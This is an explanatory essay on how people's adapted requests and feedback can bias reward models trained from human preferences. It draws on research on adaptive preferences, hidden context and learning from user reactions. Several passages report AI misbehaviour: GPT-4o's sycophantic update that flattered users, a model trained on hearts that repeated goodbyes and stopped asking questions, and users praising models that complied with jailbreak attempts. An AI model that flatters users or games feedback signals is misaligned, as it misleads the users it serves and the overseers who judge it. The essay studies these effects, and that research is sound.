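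Holding people to their first standard wouldn't necessarily give truer ratings. One participant admitted marking answers as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues suspect that standards would keep shifting even with more time, because they depend on the particular answers people see, and a new model could start the process again.

According to the economic theory in *Preference Discovery* (2018), people who learn their tastes only through experience will never learn some of them, because trying something new means giving up something else. Similarly, a traveller who only sees lists of hotels may never find out whether they would enjoy a trip planned around short days. So answers can teach people what they want, but mostly about the kinds of answer they get.

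### Sour grapes

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what is available. The social theorist Jon Elster's main example is the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (1983), Elster asks why a society should judge its choices by how well they satisfy people's wants if a lack of options shaped those wants. The fox loses no satisfaction when he is kept from the grapes, but he only thinks they are sour because he can't have them. A thumbs-up has the same weakness, since a traveller who has given up on getting help with the pace of a trip may be sincerely pleased with a list of hotels.

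*The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns on LibreTexts, compares the main accounts of adaptive preferences. Elster thought people adapt their preferences unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. The economist Amartya Sen focused on people in severe poverty who say they are content because they have learned to expect little, and argued that happiness is therefore a poor measure of wellbeing. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to people who do not want basic freedoms and opportunities because of injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit.

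Serene Khader, another philosopher, counts a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing. Wanting a list of hotels hardly does, since a badly paced holiday is far less serious than poverty or oppression. Elster's account fits the traveller better because it concerns only how a want changes, whatever the stakes. But Khader also requires that the person would probably not have formed the preference in better circumstances, and that condition is useful here.

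### Would the traveller go back?

That condition suggests testing whether people who use chatbots would return to an old want if the system could meet it. Those who would return to it had resigned themselves to less. Those who know both options well and still prefer the new one have made an informed change to what they want.

Suppose the traveller no longer mentions the parent even to a human travel agent, so what they want seems to have changed. A new chatbot then asks who is travelling, and offers a hotel with a lift and one short outing a day. A traveller who had only given up on getting such help would gladly accept. Another might decline because they have tried such plans before and found that the parent prefers to decide each morning, so a well-placed hotel is all they need. Both would have typed "paris hotels", so the query alone wouldn't distinguish them. The same test works for the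 proper nouns. If the two participants went back to requiring "every" once a model could manage it, they had lowered their standard to suit the old model.

A refusal can be misleading, though. Mongin (1991) explains in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* that, in Elster's scheme, habit and learning look much the same from outside. A farmer who returns to the countryside after working in the city may have compared the two lives and chosen the rural one, or may simply be attached to it. A traveller may likewise turn down the new plan out of habit, so a refusal is better evidence of what they prefer after they have taken a trip or two planned that way.

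Mongin also questions whether people can always evaluate options that don't yet exist. Asking travellers whether they would like a chatbot to plan gentle days therefore gives weaker evidence of what they want than letting them use one that does.

Acceptance can also mislead, because an attractive demonstration may create a want that the person didn't have before. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI. If so, checking that a system satisfied the wants people expressed isn't enough to tell whether it respected those wants or shaped them. Old emails to a travel agent would help, because they would show whether the traveller used to ask for short days. The problem would be worse if people's tastes also shifted towards whatever models produce.

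Some apparent cases of adaptation have simpler explanations. Khader warns against mistaking practical constraints or trade-offs for changed wants. The traveller may have had only two minutes before a meeting, or may have accepted a rushed trip because it was cheaper. Robeyns concludes that adaptive preferences are real but may be less common than some theorists assume. A British study she cites found that young people's aspirations reflected their social and economic background, but background is a much stronger influence than a few years of using chatbots.

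It is also unclear what a developer should do about a resigned want. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with moral preferences, suggests that AI systems should follow legitimate changes in preference and might ignore illegitimate ones, but that developers first need to know why a preference changed. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few philosophers would dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. A chatbot should still suggest hotels to a traveller who asks for them, but it could add a line offering to plan the days around whoever is coming.

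## How could adapted requests bias a preference model?

A reward model can score answers wrongly even if what people want hasn't changed. People may leave out a detail that matters, stop making some requests, or judge a machine's answers by a lower standard. They may also write so little that a paid rater has to guess what they meant. Each of these can bias the model's scores, but only under certain conditions.

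### Two wants behind one prompt

Suppose 100 people type "paris hotels", of whom 60 want a cheap room and 40 want a quiet one. Each person compares a list of cheap hotels with a list of quiet ones and picks the list that suits them. The cheap list wins by 60 to 40, so under the Bradley-Terry formula it scores ln(60/40), or about 0.41, more than the quiet list. A chatbot that maximises the score will give everyone the cheap list, because even a small lead makes it the highest-scoring answer to that prompt.

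The 100 people agreed about which list suits which traveller, and one more word from each of them would have removed the conflict. "Cheap paris hotels" and "quiet paris hotels" are different prompts, so the reward model can score the lists separately for each, and everyone can get what they want.

A missing detail does harm only if it would change which answer is best and the model can't get it elsewhere. Leaving out the colour of a suitcase does no harm. Leaving out the tired parent may be harmless too, if the chatbot has saved that fact from an earlier conversation and the developer also gives it to the reward model.

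Extra detail in a request helps only if the reward model uses it. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on pairs of answers that were equally good until the reader knew more about the request. One prompt asked for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covered nutrition and history, and the other covered the economics of the pizza trade. Without context, the models picked the intended answer 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. With a sentence or short scenario explaining what the person needed, they picked it 63% to 99% of the time. GPT-4 wrote these examples and the researchers made them ambiguous on purpose, so the results don't show how often real prompts lack such details.

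Pitis and colleagues also took real comparisons from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4 guess a likely context from the prompt and the two answers. Adding this context raised the models' agreement with people's choices by only 1 to 8 percentage points. The gain was 7 to 14 points when GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had chosen, though a context written that way may reveal the choice.

Some models ignored context. When the instructions called for bad answers, one small Llama 3 model still preferred the good answer in 87% of the pairs from one dataset.

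### When dissatisfied people stop asking

Suppose that half of the 40 people who wanted a quiet room get tired of cheap lists and stop asking. The next set of comparisons favours cheap by 60 to 20, and the gap grows to ln 3, or about 1.10, although nobody has changed their mind. Among those still asking, the share who are satisfied rises from 60% to 75%, so the developer may think the chatbot has improved.

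The larger gap can make the chatbot give the cheap list more often. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from the version they started with, so it may give the cheap list often rather than always. If the original version gave each list half of the time and the penalty has a weight of 0.5, the odds of a cheap list are exp(gap / 0.5). The larger gap raises these odds from 2.25 to 9, and the share of cheap lists from 69% to 90%.

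If 20 people start typing "quiet paris hotels" instead of leaving, the outcome is much better, but the comparisons for "paris hotels" still split 60 to 20.

| What people do | Choices under "paris hotels" | Score gap | People who get the list they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 type "paris hotels" | 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 60 |
| Half of those who want quiet stop asking | 60 to 20 | 1.10 | 60 |
| Half of those who want quiet add the word | 60 to 20 | 1.10 | 80 |
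| All 100 say which they want | None | – | 100 |

The table applies to a chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring answer. A developer would have to look beyond this one prompt to tell the middle two cases apart, for instance by checking whether requests for quiet hotels have gone up.

Missing requests bias the scores only if the people who leave want something different from those who stay. If half of each group left, 30 people from the cheap group and 20 from the quiet group, the remaining split would be 30 to 20 and the gap would still be 0.41. But in Castro and colleagues' model, people with unusual preferences have the most reason to give up on a chatbot, so departures are probably often uneven. It is not known how many dissatisfied people stop asking, and half is only an illustration.

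Sometimes a whole kind of request is missing from the preference data, such as help with planning short days for a frail parent. The reward model then has to extrapolate from other prompts, which may work well enough if people have asked for similar help, say with planning around a toddler or a broken leg.

### What the pooled scores measure

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what a reward model learns from data with hidden context, meaning unrecorded facts that affect people's choices. Such facts could include a user's income, a rater's instructions or, in the Paris example, whether someone wants a cheap room or a quiet one.

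Write z for the hidden fact and u(a,z) for the value of answer a to someone with that fact. The data show only how often people choose one answer over another:

p(a,b) = share of people for whom u(a,z) is greater than u(b,z), counting ties as half

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. The Borda count of an answer a is the average of p(a,b) across the answers b, or roughly how often a wins against the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below them.

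With two answers, the Borda count follows the majority. To see what it leaves out, suppose the chatbot can also give a third answer, a mixed list of cheap hotels and quiet ones, which everyone finds nearly as useful as their ideal list.

| Answer | Value to the 60 who want cheap | Value to the 40 who want quiet | Average value | Average share of wins against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap list | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
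| Mixed list | 8 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Quiet list | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The mixed list has the highest average value, but training ranks the cheap list first because 60 people prefer it to the mixed one. The comparisons don't record that these 60 people would lose little if they got the mixed list instead, or that the other 40 would find the cheap list useless.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example with higher stakes. A chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users are from high-income families. These users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Its answers become slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the money.

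The ranking learned from pooled comparisons matches the ranking by average value if the hidden facts add the same kind of random variation to each answer, independently of the other answers. The Paris example doesn't meet this condition because wanting quiet raises the value of one list and lowers the value of another. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. They don't claim that average value is always the right goal, since it could let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else.

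They also found that hidden context affected a reward model trained on real data. Raters had judged half of a public dataset for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but the training data didn't label which was which. The researchers then tested the model on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both halves. The hidden context here was the raters' instructions, not something users had left out, but the reward model was missing information in the same way.

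### The other answers matter too

The scores also depend on which answers people had to choose between. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the data. The scores need not reproduce the result of any particular pairing.

We can see the effect by adding a third list to the earlier example of the cheap and quiet lists. The new list is a slightly worse copy of one of those two. Everyone prefers the original to the copy, and people compare every pair equally often.

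| Lists compared | Cheap list's average wins | Quiet list's average wins | Cheap list's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and quiet | 60% | 40% | 0.41 |
| Cheap, quiet and a worse cheap list | 80% | 40% | 1.24 |
| Cheap, quiet and a worse quiet list | 60% | 70% | −0.31 |

In the last row, the quiet list scores higher than the cheap one because it won every comparison with its own copy, even though 60 of the 100 people would still choose the cheap list. Adding a worse cheap list widens the original gap more than losing half of the dissatisfied users did.

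According to Munos and colleagues, the scores depend on which answers people compare unless the Bradley-Terry formula fits every pairing exactly. An exact fit is unlikely when people who want different things type the same prompt. The answers often come from the developer's current chatbot, so a chatbot that already tends to suggest cheap hotels could supply mostly lists of cheap hotels for the next round of training.

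Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers together and predicts what share of people would choose the first. In principle, it would predict that 60% of people would choose cheap over quiet in all three rows of the table. With limited data, it could still be less accurate for answers that people rarely compared.

This wouldn't solve the problem of people who leave. If 20 of those who want quiet stop asking, the correct prediction is that 75% of the remaining users prefer the cheap list. The researchers then train the chatbot to give answers that people prefer to any rival's at least half the time. With only the two lists to choose from, that still means always giving the cheap one.

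Their method does help in some cases with more answers. In one example, three groups of almost equal size have conflicting preferences. A chatbot that maximises a reward model's score can switch completely from one answer to another when one group grows slightly. Their method gives a mixture of the three answers that changes gradually, so losing a few users from one group would matter less.

### Judging by a lower standard

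Lowered standards need not affect comparisons. If a traveller is equally forgiving of both lists, each list gains the same amount and the gap between them does not change. The choice is then as informative about the traveller's preferences as it would have been with a travel agent.

Forgiving one response more than the other does change the result. Suppose a traveller who wants quiet would value the quiet list at 2 and the cheap list at 0 if a travel agent had written them. The formula gives an 88% chance of choosing the quiet list. But the traveller doesn't expect a chatbot to think about noise, so they forgive the cheap list for ignoring it and value that list at 1. The chance of choosing the quiet list falls to 73%, and the reward model gives quiet too little weight.

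A thumbs-up is easier to distort than a choice between two answers, because people judge the answer against their own idea of "good enough". If everyone becomes more lenient, answers that used to get a thumbs-down start getting a thumbs-up. The developer can still rank answers by their share of thumbs-ups as long as some people still reject the worse ones. Once nearly every answer gets a thumbs-up, the ratings contain little information about what would be better.

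These effects follow from how the ratings work, but their size depends on how people judge machines in practice. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, some participants relaxed their rule about proper nouns, which shows that standards can shift but not that they shifted because people were judging a machine.

### Guessing for a stranger

Paid raters have to guess what a stranger wanted from the prompt alone, as Pitis and colleagues describe. Short prompts make this harder, and the data will be biased if the raters' guesses differ from what the users wanted. If 90 out of 100 raters assume that someone who types "paris hotels" wants a cheap room, the gap becomes ln 9, or about 2.20, instead of 0.41.

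Raters can exaggerate the majority's preference even if they know the true figures. Suppose 60% of travellers want cheap rooms and 40% want quiet ones. A careful rater who knows this may reasonably choose a list of cheap rooms over a list of quiet ones, because it is more likely to suit the traveller. If 100 raters all reason this way, the quiet list gets no votes. To reproduce the real split, 40 of them would have to imagine a traveller who wants quiet.

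Pitis and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. For a single traveller, the error in the score gap is at most the sum of two parts:

Error ≤ error when the context is known + change in the learned gap caused by guessing the wrong context

Suppose a traveller wants a quiet room, and a list of cheap hotels should score 2 points below a list of quiet ones. A reward model given this preference scores the cheap list 1.8 points below, an error of 0.2. If the scoring is instead based on a wrong guess that the traveller wants a cheap room, the cheap list scores 1.9 points above. The error is then 3.9 points, of which 3.7 come from the wrong guess, so a model that was better at judging hotel lists would hardly reduce it.

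Many test prompts leave raters in this position. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, collected 3,580 queries from five datasets used to compare language models. Three language models all judged that 1,881 of the queries (53%) needed more context. The researchers then had the models write follow-up questions and possible answers. For a request to plan five days in Switzerland, these covered the budget, favourite activities and whether the person was travelling alone or with others.

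Human raters who saw this added context agreed with one another more often, by about 3 to 9 percentage points, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. When the answers stayed the same, adding context never changed which of two chatbots the human raters preferred overall. But it reversed the winner in all three comparisons when language models were the judges. The human results come from only 100 queries per pair of chatbots, so they could miss smaller effects. And since the added context was invented, the results can't show whether the raters had originally guessed what the real users wanted.

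Raters without enough information may also judge answers on something else. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces some disagreements between raters to incomplete prompts, where each answer fits a different reasonable reading, such as a question from a beginner or one from an expert. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that when answers have different strengths, raters base their judgement on whichever quality stands out. If they are comparing two lists of Paris hotels, this could be the layout. In the study by Malaviya and colleagues, raters who had context cited surface features such as style less often as reasons for their judgements.

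### Does the wording itself do harm?

Clipped or blunt wording doesn't necessarily bias a reward model if the meaning stays the same, as it seems to have done in the customer service messages that Zhang and Yu studied. But the model still has to learn that different wordings can mean the same thing, and existing reward models learn this imperfectly.

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 reward models by changing prompts or answers in ways meant to keep their meaning, then measuring whether each model became less confident in the better answer. On chat questions, extra spaces around the punctuation in a prompt significantly lowered the confidence of 3 models, and typing errors did so for 11. Changes to the answers had larger effects, with synonym replacement affecting 20 models and translation into another language affecting 22. None of the changes turned full sentences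 into keywords, so the test covers only part of how people adapt their wording.

Larger changes in wording can reduce a reward model's accuracy more. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, paraphrased both the prompts and the answers, a reward model trained in the usual way lost 5 to 12 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the kind of task. When they trained a model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase, paraphrasing lowered accuracy on ordinary chat by 1.4 points instead of 5.0. Using paraphrased prompts in training worked less well in their early tests.

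The wording of a request can also convey part of what the person wants. *RMGAP* (2026) includes a terse, formal definition of armed robbery for someone who asks for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one for someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. When people write to another person, their tone may hint at the kind of answer they would like. If they type the same keywords to a machine whatever they need, the request loses that information along with its style.

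A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trained reward models on adapted and unadapted versions of the same requests. Wu and colleagues' training experiment comes close, but it varied the answers rather than the requests. Zang and colleagues trained chatbots with ten existing reward models, once on clean prompts and once in a setting with altered prompts and answers. The reward models that had done worst in their tests tended to produce the chatbots whose performance dropped most with the alterations. But the reward models stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show what reward models would learn from adapted requests.

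Researchers could test for this bias directly by asking people with the same need to write to a travel agent and to a chatbot, then choose between the same answers. They could train one reward model on each set of requests and check both models against what people said in interviews that they wanted. They would also have to record the needs that people mentioned to the agent but not to the chatbot, since the comparison would otherwise leave them out.

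## What do models learn from the feedback users leave in real conversations?

Asking people to write every request twice, once to a travel agent and once to a chatbot, would be slow and expensive. Developers already have much more evidence from the reactions and follow-up messages people leave during ordinary use.

The simplest signal is a click on a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart, which rates one answer. A reward model can learn to predict these ratings, but people rarely click. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand.

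Developers therefore also use implicit feedback, meaning signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what people do next, such as thanking the chatbot, complaining, correcting it, rephrasing the request or leaving. A developer can sort these reactions into good and bad, then train the model towards answers that drew good reactions and away from answers that drew bad ones. The developer can instead use the content of the message. If someone asks for a label on a graph's y-axis, a model can produce a labelled version for the developer to train on.

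### Why did the user ask again?

Suppose the traveller who typed "paris hotels" gets ten central hotels and then writes "quiet paris hotels with a lift". The list may have been poor. Or it may have been a fair answer to two words, and the traveller learned from it that the chatbot could use more detail. Or the traveller may not have cared about noise until one of the descriptions mentioned a busy street, in which case what the traveller wants has changed.

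The log contains the same two messages under all three explanations, but each explanation calls for different training. If the list was poor, its score for "paris hotels" should go down. If the traveller has learned how to ask, the list's score can stay the same, and the developer should use the exchange to learn which hotels suit the longer request. If the traveller's preference is new, the list was right when the chatbot gave it.

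Researchers disagree on how to classify users' follow-up messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, count rephrasing as negative feedback. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding failures in conversations with AI agents, also treats a rephrased question as a sign of dissatisfaction. It even counts an abrupt end to a session as an explicit sign, although people also leave once they have what they came for. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, group substantial reformulations with changes of topic, but count refinements of the first prompt as feedback. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, warn that a follow-up may just move the task forward, and that someone who writes a terse prompt doesn't necessarily want a terse answer.

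These choices affect how much feedback researchers find. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify messages in WildChat and found feedback in about 38% of those after the first in each conversation. Liu and colleagues labelled WildChat messages by hand and found it in 92%. Their sample was only 34 conversations, which were longer than usual, and feedback is more common late in a conversation. But they also found feedback in the second message of 30 of the 34 conversations, so much of the gap probably comes from the definitions.

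### Can anyone tell when a user is dissatisfied?

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 34 from WildChat and 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They used five categories of feedback from an earlier study. One is praise. In the other four, which are negative, the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says it is wrong and explains how to fix it, or asks for something that was missing. Praise was rare, but feedback of some kind appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in the LMSYS conversations, and in 109 of 111 messages from the fifth onwards across both collections.

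Two researchers independently labelled about half the conversations. Their agreement on the detailed categories was 0.60, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so even careful readers sometimes classified the same message differently.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did much worse when Liu and colleagues gave it the conversations with instructions and worked examples. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Flagging messages at random would have been right slightly more often, since 67% of all the messages in that test contained feedback.

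A user's next message may not reveal much about how they felt, even to newer models that should read messages better than GPT-4o-mini does. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. About 18% of the 824 user messages came straight after such an answer. The researchers scored each detection method by its average precision, which is about 18% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. GPT-5.1 scored 26% when given only the user's message, and the best of the other methods reached 33%.

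Showing GPT-5.1 the chatbot's answer as well lowered its score to about 20%. In one conversation, a user who had just received programming advice pasted in a line of code, and GPT-5.1 mistook this change of subject for dissatisfaction.

Comparing a message with the same user's previous one helped some methods. One dissatisfied user had asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop, then replied only "SHORTER". Other people always write such short messages, particularly if they are used to typing keywords into search engines. A developer who doesn't know how someone usually writes could mistake this habit for annoyance.

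### Praise for the wrong reasons

Even praise can be hard to interpret, because people sometimes give it for bad answers. Liu and colleagues used their detector to collect 1,000 prompts from each collection whose answers users had praised, and compared them with random prompts. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic. When the researchers read some of these exchanges, they found users congratulating the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

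They also scored the prompts on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity. In LMSYS, prompts that led to praise averaged 0.18, compared with 0.31 for random ones, and many of the praised prompts were attempts to get around the model's safety rules. In WildChat, prompts that led to praise averaged 0.33, compared with 0.31 for random ones.

Specificity alone was lower before praise in both collections, at 0.12 against 0.31 in LMSYS and 0.17 against 0.24 in WildChat. Many of the praised exchanges in WildChat were creative, and a request for a poem may need little detail. The comparison is rough because the detector is so weak, but it is a reason not to assume that a happy user has told the chatbot everything that mattered.

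Politeness can mislead a model too. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models shop for simulated customers. Each night, the shopping model trained on the purchases that a second model judged successful from the customer's reaction. One customer asked for loafers, got nothing and ended with "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The second model gave this its top score. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 out of 100 and never recovered.

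Kongsilp then built a version that first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. The share of polite failures that it misclassified as successes fell from 15.8% to 1.0%.

Careful reading didn't help when customers didn't know what had happened. In a customer service test, an agent was supposed to change bookings and orders in a database that the customer couldn't see. About 80% of the conversations that the improved version accepted were failures in which the customer had sincerely thanked the agent. The customers were simulated and the models tiny, so the figures don't carry over to real chatbots. But a traveller who thanks a chatbot for a list of hotels is in a similar position if they have never seen a trip planned around short days.

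### Training on complaints

Because praise was linked to bad prompts, Liu and colleagues focused on complaints. They gave GPT-4o-mini a user's request, the original answer and the complaint, and had it write a better answer. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the improved answer to the original request, without the complaint. For comparison, they trained the same models on GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to random requests.

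They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions written by researchers, and on 500 longer and more complex user requests from WildBench. Higher scores are better on both, but the two scales are not comparable.

| Model and source of training data | MT-Bench: random requests | MT-Bench: complaints | WildBench: random requests | WildBench: complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
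| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.96 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

Training on complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench but hurt in all four on WildBench. Most of the harm came from using the content of the complaints. When GPT-4o-mini answered the same requests without seeing the complaints, WildBench scores stayed close to those for random requests in three of the four cases and fell by less than five points in the fourth.

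Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows them less closely. Another of their results fits this explanation, in which a reward model compared answers written with and without the complaint. It preferred the answer written with the complaint 19% of the time when it was given only the original LMSYS request, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint.

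Similarly, if our traveller follows "paris hotels" with "somewhere quiet", training on the exchange may teach a model to suggest quiet hotels to everyone who types "paris hotels".

### Four methods that report gains

Other researchers have had more success. Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions from users, while Jin and colleagues used follow-up messages and summaries of each user's history. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses whatever the user wrote next as the training signal, without first labelling it as good or bad. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses answers that left users dissatisfied as examples of what to avoid.

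| Method | Training data | Main gain | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | A million answers, 10% of them with hearts | 9.7% or 28% more hearts, depending on the weight given to them | Live comparison with at least a million prompts per version |
| Jin and colleagues | WildChat conversations | Win rate against ChatGPT's original answers up from 32.5% to 52.0% | Language model judging the same users' later conversations |
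| Kleine Buening and colleagues | 14,000 conversations from a part of WildChat rich in feedback | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test, up from 49.3% to 51.9% | Standard benchmarks, plus simulated users |
| Wang and colleagues (DRIFT) | About 11,000 dissatisfied conversations from WildChat | WildBench score up from 48.7 to 51.7 | Benchmarks, one of them made from WildChat prompts |

Of the four tests, only the test of hearts measured how real users of a deployed chatbot reacted. The 28% rise took hearts from 100 to about 128 per 100,000 messages. The extra hearts came mostly in role play, relationship support and casual chat, and the chatbot's tone became more cheerful.

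The model trained on heart reactions also learned to say goodbye more often. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. In the version trained most strongly on hearts, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye several times in a row. This version's score from a separate reward model for helpfulness fell by 16%.

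Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many messages with a question. Many of these questions were general offers of further help, but a chatbot that avoids questions is also less likely to ask who is travelling. Asking fewer questions would still count as an improvement in the live test if it earned more hearts.

Jin and colleagues came closest to following individual people. In their main method, a model rewrites an answer using the user's follow-up, then learns to prefer the rewrite to the original. To test it, they held back the last five conversations from each of 100 users and had OpenAI's o3 judge the new answers, using a summary of what each user had seemed to prefer earlier. That summary would miss any need a user never typed. The researchers also chose only users with at least ten conversations and plenty of feedback, so the test leaves out anyone who gave up early.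 Ten human judges, who weren't the original users either, preferred the new answers to the untrained model's about 73% of the time.

Their gains depended heavily on filtering. They dropped rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without the filters, the gain fell from about 23 points to 2.5. Many follow-ups were poor guides, but a filter like this could also remove a reasonable but unusual request if the reward model scores the resulting rewrite too low.

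Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid labels by asking how the follow-up changes the model's own predictions. For each word, or part of a word, in the original answer, they calculate:

Signal = ln P(word, given the request and the follow-up) − ln P(word, given the request alone)

Suppose a model gives "Hey" a 20% chance as the first word of an email. The user then asks for a more formal version, and when the model takes that request into account, the chance falls to 5%. The training signal is ln(0.05/0.20), about −1.39, which makes "Hey" less likely next time. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing, so a new topic is unlikely to be misread as feedback on the email.

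The method can't distinguish between a bad first answer and a prompt that left something out. If the traveller's second message mentions the tired parent, the general list will look worse in hindsight, even though it suited the original two-word prompt. Standard benchmarks would not detect the problem, because they test how well an answer fits the prompt as written. The tests with simulated users wouldn't either, because the researchers gave each user a definite preference and had it respond accordingly. The method adapted to one simulated user within about 50 exchanges, but real people may not know their preferences that clearly, or bother to state them.

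GPT-4 labelled users as dissatisfied in 12% of the conversations that Wang and colleagues used for DRIFT, and as satisfied in 5%. Because dissatisfaction is more common, their method pairs an answer the user disliked with a new one written by the model, and treats the new one as better without checking that it is.

The method also worked when Wang and colleagues replaced the answers users disliked with ones that GPT-4 had scored poorly. The smaller of their two models gained 2.3 points on WildBench instead of 3.0, and the larger gained 4.2 instead of 3.3. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the training method rather than from users' complaints in particular. WildBench prompts also come from WildChat, whose users aren't typical, so the training and test data probably reflect many of the same user habits.

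### When the ratings go up

These results support training on user feedback for some purposes. People's follow-ups contain corrections and preferences that a model can use and that paid raters may never think of. The gains are much weaker evidence that this training captures wants people don't express.

Suppose 1,000 travellers ask a chatbot for hotels in Paris, and 100 of them would like a trip with short days but don't mention it. The chatbot gives everyone a list and gets 600 thumbs-ups, 60 of them from those 100 people. After training on this feedback, it gives tidier lists and gets 700 thumbs-ups, 70 of them from the same group. The travellers do like the new lists better. But the chatbot still hasn't helped any of the 100 with the pace of their trip, even though their ratings rose as much as everyone else's.

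A test that uses the same kind of feedback as the training can also miss problems the training caused. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

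OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company did not say how much the ratings alone contributed to the flattery.

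Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal the company had just added to training. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response.

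## Do people behave differently when they know a machine is learning from them?

Most people who click a thumbs-up are just reacting to an answer. But a traveller who knows that a chatbot learns from ratings might give a good list of hotels a thumbs-down, hoping that next time it will ask who is travelling. This is pedagogic behaviour, which means acting to teach an observer what one wants instead of just pursuing it. A developer who took the thumbs-down as a rating of the list would wrongly conclude that the list was bad.

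### Turning down money to train an AI

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis have studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If they reject it, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon in every round as a reminder. The control group heard nothing about training.

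In the first experiment, 110 people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than 103 controls. A second experiment added a group of 107 people who believed they were training an AI that only others would meet. They rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the 101 controls. So participants weren't just trying to get better offers later. The gap between trainers and controls, calculated from the published test statistics, was about a third of a standard deviation in the first experiment and about two thirds in the second.

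Participants sacrificed little money. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. People generally accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so the effect might shrink with larger sums. But users lose no money by giving a thumbs-down, so the low-stakes result is more relevant to ratings.

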